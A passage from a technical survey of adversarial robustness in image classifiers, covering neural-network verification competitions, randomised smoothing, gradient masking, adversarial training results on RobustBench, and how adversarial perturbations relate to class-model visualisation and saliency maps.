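Verifier developers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on standard hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks of the previous round, which α,β-CROWN won. This verifier computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits cases where the bounds are too loose.

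One task uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Proofs about these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, each verification tool had a limit of 116 seconds per property. Another task uses two much larger CIFAR-100 networks, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds per image. One of them is almost a standard ResNet-18. These two networks were trained using a bound that verifiers also rely on, which makes proofs easier.

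Robustness is harder to prove for transformers. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the tools had to prove robustness at 1/255 rather than the usual 8/255. The competition also includes VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. The properties to be proved for it range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. A task's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solves it, because a tool that runs out of time scores zero.

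Verifiers can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One set of tasks consists of networks with planted adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding, so any tool that certifies one of these networks as robust has a bug.

The two bounds nearly meet for one CIFAR-10 network trained for provable robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists its accuracy at 8/255 as 32.24% by proof and 32.64% under attack. On a test set of 10,000 images, only about 40 survive the attack without being proven robust. But this network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The best network on the leaderboard has no proof of robustness but labels 73.71% correctly under attack.

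### Randomised smoothing

Another way to get a proof is to change the classifier. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this smoothed classifier can't change its label within a certain L2 distance, whatever the network inside it looks like. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the top label to a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, the guaranteed distance is

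R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the network's decision boundary is flat. Moving the image a distance R straight towards that boundary lowers the top label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), and no other boundary with the same p can lower it faster. The label therefore cannot change until this expression falls to one half, at R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

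With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. On a 150,528-value photograph, noise with this σ has an L2 length of about 194, so the network has to recognise very noisy pictures to give a modest guarantee. An L2 distance of 1.16 also guarantees little under L-infinity, because changing every value by the same amount, less than one grey level, is enough to reach it.

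Nobody can compute p exactly, so a program estimates it from samples, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above about 0.99993, which limits the guaranteed distance to about 3.8σ. Smoothing works with networks far too large for exact solvers, but each prediction requires running the network many times. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

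### When only the search fails

Without a proof, a failed search may mean that there is no misclassified image within the budget or that the search missed it. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient misleading or useless but leaves misclassified images about as close as before. A defence can do this simply by multiplying the class scores by a large constant, as defensive distillation in effect did.

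k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020, keeps only the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the scores jump, and the gradient at one image is of little use for predicting the scores of nearby images. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with this defence at 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard AutoAttack tests. Another run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square, which doesn't use gradients, lowered this to 7.40%. An attack designed for this defence reduced another network's robust accuracy to 0.16%.

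*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes a defence that adds a new block to an existing robust model. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28% for the combination and 66.58% for the original model. Evaluators then made adversarial examples on the original model and tested them on the combination, which lowered its accuracy to 64.20%. The apparent gain of almost five points arose because the new block made it harder for AutoAttack to find adversarial examples.

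MeanSparse, a 2024 defence, removes small variations of a network's internal features around their mean. When its developers added it to the best model on the leaderboard, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, a technique called BPDA, reduced accuracy to 73.10%. The defence therefore brought no demonstrated gain, though the original model may not have faced an equally well-adapted attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the 75.28% figure and calls the defended model the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

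These cases suggest several checks. A search without gradients shouldn't beat one with gradients, since it has less information. Examples transferred from another network shouldn't beat examples computed on the network itself. If many more steps or restarts keep lowering the accuracy, the search hasn't finished. An evaluator who knows how the defence works should also design an attack against it.

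Raising the budget is another way to check the attack. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same mid-grey rectangle. The classifier must give them all the same label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. A higher measured accuracy means that the attack is missing adversarial examples within the budget.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set three conditions for entering *RobustBench*. A network must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. They argue that defences which break these conditions often only hinder gradient-based attacks, with exceptions such as smoothing, which comes with a proof. MeanSparse met the conditions, so they don't guarantee that AutoAttack's number is correct. The leaderboard therefore also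 accepts results from stronger attacks and ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

### Curves instead of a single budget

Scionis and colleagues estimated the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget for 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images per model and four norms. They used 17 of the models to choose combinations of attacks and tested those combinations on the other 13.

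AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so they ran it at about ten budgets per model and joined the points into a curve. They judged each method by how close its curve came to the best curve from all their attacks. Their own combination, using 12,000 passes through the network per image, came at least as close as AutoAttack on all 13 models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. This comparison somewhat favours them because the best curve comes from their own pool of attacks.

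At AutoAttack's own reference budgets, the results depend more on the norm. Under L2, the new combination's estimates of robust accuracy were 1.5 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's on average, and never higher. For one ImageNet network at an L2 length of 3, it lowered the estimate from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack's estimates were slightly lower, by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack's L-infinity results therefore look fairly reliable for defences that don't hide their gradients. The new combination uses only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues say it doesn't faithfully test defences that hide their gradients.

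On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together scored 58.9% at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, below another network's 70.3%, but it scored higher than that network at larger budgets. Rankings also changed with the budget on ImageNet, where all ten networks moved by at least two places under L-infinity.

The choice of norm matters even more. The table gives the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks in percent.

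| Norm used in training | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L-infinity, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| L2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| L1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| L0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The network trained against L-infinity attacks is the most robust of all 20 under that norm, but an L1 attack makes it misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly. A single robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the norm and the perturbation budget.

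Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, which avoids choosing a single budget. This area equals the average minimal distance over the test images, counting images the network already mislabels as zero. They divide it by the area for a hypothetical network whose minimal distance on each image is the largest found for any real network. The best CIFAR-10 network under L-infinity reaches 87.7%, so other networks still do better on some images.

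To save computation, they also suggest rejecting a new network if a quick search already puts its curve below an established network's full-search curve, since more searching can only lower the new network's curve. This is sensible in practice but not conclusive, because the established network's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it too.

### Training as a min-max problem

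Szegedy's group had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data in 2013. Mądry and colleagues made this the whole training objective:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + r, y) ],

where w stands for the network's weights. The inner problem is the fixed-budget search for the most damaging perturbation of one image. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the loss is the one at the perturbed image. The program repeats four steps:

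1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, typically for about ten steps, to find a perturbation r that makes the loss high.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss at x + r with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, then go on to the next batch.

The third step holds r fixed, even though the most damaging perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, where r is the only maximiser, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient with r held fixed. In practice the gradient is an approximation, because PGD may not find the true maximum and deep networks don't fully satisfy the theorem's smoothness conditions.

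With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Using a single step takes much less compute but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack and suddenly loses its robustness to longer searches. Training then produces unintended gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks reached about 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other AutoAttack tests found nothing that APGD had missed, which is some evidence against masking. One multi-step method still did better, but it used several times as much compute.

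Training for too long can also lower robust accuracy on test images. When a ResNet-18 trains against ten-step PGD, this accuracy jumps after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then declines. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this robust overfitting, and finds that it disappears on CIFAR-10 with a bilevel formulation, in which the attacker and the network have different objectives. Most training programs keep the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images.

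### How much robustness training has gained

These are some of RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network and extra data, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
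| 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

For nearly three quarters of the test images, no attack so far has found an image within eight grey levels of the original that the best adversarially trained network misclassifies. For about another fifth, the network labels the original correctly, but an attack finds a misclassified image within that distance. Without adversarial training, an attack succeeds within that distance on practically every image.

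More training data accounts for much of the improvement. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that one architecture reached 57.14% accuracy under attack without extra data and 65.87% with it. Model size also matters. In 2023, networks trained with synthetic images reached 67.31% with a medium-sized architecture and 70.69% with a larger one, although the larger one was also trained on more images.

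On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 4/255. Adversarial training raises the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 to 34.96% but lowers its clean accuracy by 12.5 points, to 64.02%. The best network in the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy, but it is a much larger and newer transformer, so comparing it with the ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't show this loss in clean accuracy.

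Bunzel measured this cost for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data set and budget | Compared with the same or a similar architecture | Compared with the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
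| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | −17.5 | −29.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary networks exaggerates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often have better architectures and far more training data. Comparing models by architecture is fairer but rough. Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half of the networks, and many robust models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked. The extra data probably hides some of the loss.

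The averages also include many older networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than RobustBench's ordinary network, although it is far larger, and 5.8 points below the best ordinary result of 99.5%. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that combines an ordinary network with a robust one, reaches 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under attack. This is 1.5 points higher than the most robust network on clean images and four points lower under attack.

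### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the amount of training data, the quality of the synthetic images and the computation required. Earlier record-holders had used more computation than they needed for their level of robustness. By balancing these quantities better, Bartoldson's group beat the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when running the trained network. Their best network then added about three percentage points.

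The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will grow slowly and level off at about 90%, so going far beyond the current record by scale alone would be impractical. This prediction extrapolates from existing training methods and data, and a new method could follow a different curve.

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the adversarial images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the images no longer clearly showed their original class, so the labels used to score the network were no longer valid for them. These invalid labels explain part of the remaining gap to 100%, but the estimated human accuracy is still about 16 points above the best network's.

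As of April 2026, no later network on RobustBench had beaten the 2024 record. The leaderboard lists only submitted networks, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

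## How adversarial perturbation relates to class-model visualisation

A search for an adversarial example starts from a photograph and stays close to it. Almost the same program produces a picture of a class, called a class-model visualisation, if it starts from a blank image and can change it a great deal. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, appear to have been the first to make such pictures with a network trained on ImageNet. They posted their paper in December 2013, the same month that Szegedy's group posted its paper on adversarial examples.

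### Drawing a class from a blank image

Let S_c(I) be the score that a network gives class c for an image I. With the weights fixed, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image that solves

maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖₂².

The first term rewards a high score, the second penalises large pixel values, and the positive constant λ sets the balance. They used gradient ascent on the pixels, which Erhan and colleagues had introduced in 2009 to find out what single units in a network respond to. The search started from an image of zeros. The group had subtracted the average training image from every picture before training, so zero stands for that average, not black. They added the average back to display the result.

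They maximised the class score because the softmax probability can rise without it. Take the bus picture with scores of 5, 3 and 1. If the search lowered the scores for "ostrich" and "cat" by 3 each, the probability of "bus" would go from 0.87 to 0.99, although nothing in the picture had become more like a bus. In terms of gradients, the direction that raises the logarithm of the probability fastest is

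∇S_c − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇Sⱼ,

so the search spends part of its effort on getting away from other classes. Simonyan and colleagues tried the probability too, and the pictures were less clear.

The published class-model images, which include a goose and a kit fox, are recognisable but odd because they repeat parts of the object, seen from different sides, within the same image. The objective has no term requiring a single complete goose, so a second head raises the score further, and only the penalty on its pixels counts against it.

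In the university lecture *Optimizing inputs*, Fleuret describes the same fault in pictures made with VGG16. The parts are there, but their number and arrangement are wrong. Some pictures also contain things that tend to appear near the object. The "king crab" picture has legs and also rectangular shapes, which Fleuret attributes to photographs of crabs served on plates in restaurants.

### The saliency map

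The same 2013 paper introduced a second kind of picture, which shows the pixels in a particular photograph that affect the class score most. For a linear score, S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c, these are the pixels with the largest weights. For a deep network, the gradient g = ∂S_c/∂I at a given photograph I₀ replaces the weights. This is the same kind of linear approximation that the fast gradient sign method uses.

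At each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest absolute value of g across the three colour channels. Computing the map requires one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues also describe the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. To raise the score by δ through one pixel value alone, one has to change that value by about δ/|gᵢ|, so a bright spot on the map marks a pixel that needs little change. If all pixels may change, the shortest way to raise the linear approximation by δ is a step like DeepFool's,

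r = δg/‖g‖₂².

To first order, a saliency map shows the smallest adversarial perturbation with its signs removed. The match is only approximate because the map uses the gradient of one class's score, whereas an adversarial search has to make one class overtake another and so depends on the difference between their gradients. The fast gradient sign method keeps the signs of its own gradient and discards the sizes.

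To see whether the maps locate objects, the group entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They took the colours of the brightest 5% of pixels on the map as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background. A standard colour-segmentation program then filled in the outline. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although the network had never been given an object's position in training. The input gradient of an ordinary network carries information about where the object is, even though it may look like noise pixel by pixel.

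### One objective for both

Visualisation and adversarial search differ in the image from which the penalty measures distance. Calling that image I₀, one can write both problems as

maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I − I₀‖₂².

If I₀ is the zero image, the optimisation is Simonyan's class-model visualisation. If I₀ is a photograph of something outside the target class and λ is large, it is a targeted adversarial search in penalty form, with the perturbation r = I − I₀.

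For a linear score, the solution takes one line. The gradient of the objective is w_c − 2λ(I − I₀), and setting it to zero gives

I = I₀ + w_c/(2λ).

If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the program adds the same pattern, the weights of class c divided by 2λ, to any starting image. This pattern is the visualisation when the starting image is blank and the adversarial perturbation when the starting image is a photograph.

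The two-class linear classifier used earlier had 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a margin of 3. Adding the pattern shifts the score by ‖w‖₂²/(2λ), or 15.05/(2λ), so the label changes when λ is about 2.5. Each pixel value then moves by 0.002, half a grey level. With λ = 0.01, the same pattern has 250 times the contrast and moves each value by 0.5, enough to turn a mid-grey image entirely black and white.

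*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* carried this out on a linear classifier trained on photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Adding a fraction of the weights for "goldfish" to a photograph or to random noise made the classifier label it a goldfish. The post also compares classifiers with different amounts of weight decay. With heavy weight decay, the weight patterns were smooth and blurry, and the altered photographs looked noticeably different from the originals. With very light weight decay, the patterns were noisy, and the altered photographs were practically indistinguishable from the originals. The classifier whose weights looked better to people was therefore harder to fool but less accurate, at 1.6% compared with 3.0% for the best noisy one.

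In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, and the same calculation gives only a condition that the solution must meet:

I = I₀ + g(I)/(2λ),

where g(I) is the gradient of the class score at the final image. With a strong penalty, the final image lies so close to the photograph that the gradient has usually changed little, and the perturbation is roughly a faint copy of the gradient there. With a weak penalty, the search travels a long way and the gradient changes as it goes. The result then depends on the starting point and the step size, and different runs can end at different local maxima. So the exact match between the two patterns holds only for linear scores.

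The visualisation and adversarial programs in Fleuret's lecture are very similar, and each takes about a dozen lines. The visualisation starts from faint noise and takes 250 steps to raise the score for a class such as "paper towel", with a penalty on fine detail. The adversarial program starts from a photograph and takes 15 steps to raise the loss for the current label. It has no penalty, so the change stays small only because there are so few steps. For two photographs, the perturbations came to 1.02% and 0.27% of the image's L2 norm. The label of the first, a dog, changed from "Weimaraner" to "Labrador retriever", then "brush kangaroo" and finally "sundial". The label of the second stayed "desktop computer" until the last steps, when it changed to "desk".

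Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, raised class scores in the same networks both to visualise classes and to make adversarial examples. From a random start, 1,000 steps produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". For the adversarial example, they started from a photograph of a ladybug and raised the butterfly score for 30 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. This made a ResNet50V2 label the ladybug a butterfly. A vision transformer needed a limit of 0.05. The paper demonstrates the method on three photographs and reports no success rates, so it doesn't establish that transformers are harder to fool.

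This table compares the two searches in their usual forms.

| | Class-model visualisation | Targeted adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blank image or noise | Photograph of another class |
| Penalty | Weak, on distance from the blank image, often with a penalty on fine detail | Strong, on distance from the photograph, or a fixed limit |
| Quantity optimised | Score of one class | Loss for the target label, or its score relative to the other classes |
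| Stopping rule | The objective stops rising, or a set number of steps | The target label is reached and the distance stops shrinking, or a set number of steps |
| Success | A person recognises the class | The network gives the target label and a person sees no change |

The last row is the strangest because if a person can see the target class in the result, the visualisation has succeeded but the adversarial search has failed.

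### Confident labels for unrecognisable pictures

Even if the optimisation is the same, class-model visualisation can produce a recognisable goose while an adversarial perturbation looks like noise. The perturbation's small size partly explains this, since nobody could make out a goose drawn at a contrast of two grey levels. But researchers often magnify perturbations for display, and those for ordinary networks still look like noise. When Zhu and Cangelosi magnified theirs ten times, the perturbations for the transformer showed a checkerboard, possibly because that network cuts the image into square patches.

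Starting from a blank image doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture of the class either. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeated Simonyan's search on AlexNet. They started from the average training image with a little noise added, and stopped when the chosen class reached a probability of 99.99%. Most of the resulting pictures were unrecognisable. Adding a penalty like Simonyan's made them easier to recognise and slightly lowered the network's confidence. They also maximised the class's probability, whereas Simonyan had maximised its score, and this may have made the pictures worse.

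The main experiments used no gradients. An evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, made random changes to copies, and replaced an image whenever a copy scored higher. When every pixel could change independently, fewer than 50 generations produced, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The method worked less well on AlexNet, where the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. A second version built each image from smooth functions of pixel position, which favours symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

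Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures but got what they called "fooling images". These aren't adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because there is no original photograph whose label they should keep. Many contain some features of the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. This fits Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can often pick out AlexNet's label for such images. An image can get a high probability with only the features that separate its class from the other 999, so adding a starfish's outline doesn't help if the colours are enough.

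Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to what a classifier learns. Training fits the probability of a label given an image, and the loss doesn't depend on how likely the image itself is. Fleuret illustrates this with people's heights. If men are taller than women on average, a simple model of the two groups will be more certain that someone is a man at three metres tall than at two, although no man is three metres tall. Similarly, an image that maximises a class score can be far from any real member of the class. Noise is therefore the expected result for an ordinary network, and the recognisable goose needs an explanation.

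Training on the fooling images as an extra class didn't protect the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds. With ImageNet, the same training lowered the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had apparently learnt to detect how the images were drawn, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same smooth functions into the extra class.

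Fooling images also transfer between networks. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starts, about 64% of the images evolved on one got the same label from the other. The figure fell to about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Many of the images therefore rely on features that different networks share, but many others are specific to one network.

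### Restricting the image

One way to get recognisable pictures is to steer the search away from noise. The best-known method for this comes from *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the method penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, randomly transformed the image during the search, and represented the image by its spatial frequencies.

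The transformations, often called jitter, are small shifts or rotations applied to the image before each gradient computation. For a linear score, averaging over many shifts is the same as using a blurred copy of the weights. Fine detail cancels because a shift of one pixel inverts a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels. A deep network can respond to a beak anywhere in the image, so shifts that remove noise can leave a beak intact.

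Describing an image by its frequencies doesn't suppress fine noise on its own, although Zhu and Cangelosi credit it with doing so. The Fourier transform only rotates the axes of image space (apart from a constant factor), so a plain gradient step leads to the same image whether the program works with pixels or frequencies. To suppress the noise, the program must also take larger steps in the low frequencies than in the high ones, as the 2017 method does.

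Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get a similar effect by writing the image as a sum of components at many resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

Here each component Pᵣ is an image of r × r pixels, with r running from 1 to 224. The program enlarges the components to full size before adding them up, and it optimises them all at once. The tanh keeps the pixel values within limits, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

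This formula changes how fast different patterns grow, but not which images are possible, since the finest component alone can represent any image. Suppose the gradient for one colour is 0.001 at each of the 50,176 pixels. A step on the finest component moves each pixel in proportion to 0.001. The 1 × 1 component adds the same amount to every pixel, so its gradient is the sum, about 50, and the step moves every pixel 50,176 times as far. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001 instead, the sum is zero and the 1 × 1 component does not change. The components in between speed up patterns of intermediate size in the same way, so broad shapes grow faster than fine noise.

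Fort and Whitaker use CLIP, a type of network that converts images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, with matching pairs pointing in similar directions. Instead of a class score, the search raises the cosine of the angle between the image's list and the caption's. It takes 100 plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.2. At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in either direction, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It averages the gradients over these copies and over three CLIP networks. A run takes seconds on one graphics processor and produces fairly natural pictures of subjects such as a volcanic eruption or Cambridge on a winter night.

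Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the method to find out which parts matter. Optimising the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Using the shifted copies and the three networks gave some structure, but the picture became coherent only when they added the sum over resolutions. The comparison has pictures but no measurements, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes in general. They report that neither the shifts and noise nor the sum over resolutions is enough alone, and that one CLIP network does nearly as well as three. Some CLIP networks gave much worse pictures for no obvious reason.

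In their pictures, as in photographs, power falls with roughly the square of spatial frequency. The sum over resolutions probably accounts for much of this match, since it favours coarse patterns whatever the network has learnt, but they take the match as a sign that the method leads to natural images. They also had to steer the search away from the caption "Optical Character Recognition", because it otherwise tended to produce pictures containing the words of the caption, which can raise the score as well as a picture of what they describe.

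### Changing the network

The other remedy changes the network instead of constraining the image. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the input gradients of ordinary networks with those of networks made robust by adversarial training. They scaled and clipped the gradients for display but did not smooth them. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object.

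They then ran PGD on the same photographs against both the robust and the ordinary networks, usually with budgets much larger than those used in training. For ImageNet photographs grouped into broad animal classes, they trained the L2 robust model with a budget of 1 and ran PGD with a budget of 40. For CIFAR-10, the budgets were 0.314 for training and 4.7 for PGD. The perturbed images for the robust models often looked like members of another class, while those for the ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

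This comparison largely explains why adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks look like noise. The starting image, the search and the permitted size of the change were the same, and only the network differed, so the perturbations' small size isn't the only reason. Raising a wrong class's score in an ordinary network doesn't require anything that a person would recognise.

The linear case may explain why adversarial training helps. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε can reduce the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training penalises every nonzero weight. For pixels that are only slightly informative, the penalty outweighs the benefit of using them, and the remaining pattern concentrates on the most informative pixels. In a linear classifier for fives and sevens, Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the digit, and that adversarial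 training removed this weight. Heavy weight decay had a comparable effect in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, though through a different penalty.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied this to several image-making tasks. With one robust classifier per data set, they generated pictures, filled in missing regions, turned one kind of object into another and sharpened low-resolution images, all by taking gradient steps that raised class scores. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses the gradients of a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model, a generator that builds an image by removing noise step by step. It starts from the same contrast, that raising a class score adds meaningful features with a robust classifier but makes imperceptible, meaningless changes with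 an ordinary one.

The early evidence that robust models resemble human vision was thin. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that it was mostly visualisations and that nobody had yet studied these models in depth with human subjects. Gaziv and colleagues later did part of that work with their pictures of animals.

More robustness doesn't always give better pictures. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared the input gradients of many networks with a separate estimate of the direction in which images become more probable. The similarity, measured with LPIPS, rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. On small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust networks also lost accuracy. Given the weaknesses of LPIPS, this is only indirect evidence about human perception. But Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that they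 hadn't used to make their pictures, and found no significant relation between the models' robust accuracy and their agreement with people's choices.

### From a picture to what the network has learnt

A class-model visualisation that looks like a goose shows at most that some goose-like images get a high score. If the method restricts the image, part of the picture comes from the restriction, so it is risky to conclude that the network has learnt what a goose looks like. The same network may give an equally high score to static, in which case the restriction determines which of the two the search finds.

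Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks process photographs. They added a small detector to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation, with 99.49% accuracy. The detector's output determines which of two signals a unit passes on. One unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. They could make the visualisations of all the class units show arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

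This requires someone to tamper with the network, which Geirhos and colleagues admit may rarely be realistic, but it means that an outside auditor can't rely on visualisations of a network that somebody else has trained. They tested ordinary networks differently. If a picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, visualisations made by the 2017 method scored close to 0, meaning that they resembled photographs of their own class no more than photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

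Geirhos and colleagues accept that a drawing can be informative without matching the edges and textures of a photograph. But the mismatch extends to layers that researchers associate with parts of objects, where a good drawing of a cat should resemble a cat.

They also proved a theorem about predicting a unit's response to other images from the two images that give its highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses. Guessing the midpoint of the two values for every other image is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. No rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if one knows that the response is monotonic or convex, or that it comes from a neural network. This is a worst-case result, so a typical trained network may be more predictable.

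The theorem concerns the highest response within the pixel limits, and Simonyan's penalty changes which image is optimal. For a linear score, the image with the highest response sets each pixel to its upper or lower limit according to the sign of its weight, so the sizes of the weights are lost. The penalised solution, w_c/(2λ), keeps every weight, scaled by the same factor. For a deep network, however, the penalised solution I* only has to satisfy ∇S_c(I*) = 2λI*, so it gives the gradient at one artificial image but does not show how the network responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real images alongside them.

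*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to match real photographs of a class instead of maximising the score. It records how strongly the units in a few layers respond to the photographs, then optimises the image until it produces the same distribution of responses. This discourages a picture full of fox ears, since photographs of foxes don't produce so many strong responses to ears.

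Görgün and colleagues also fed the pictures back to the networks. A ResNet50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, but to only 21.3% of those made with the 2017 method and 29.4% of those made with MACO, a refinement from 2023. The low rates are surprising because both older methods maximise the score for that label. Görgün and colleagues attribute them to irrelevant features that lead the network to other classes. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's, 6.7% of the 2017 method's and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures were also the easiest to understand.

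VITAL should do better on the layer-by-layer test, at least in the layers it matches, because it optimises something close to what the test measures. But its target already contains the statistics of real photographs of the class, so a recognisable result is less surprising than one obtained from the class score alone. It is also weaker evidence about what an image must contain for the network to assign that label.

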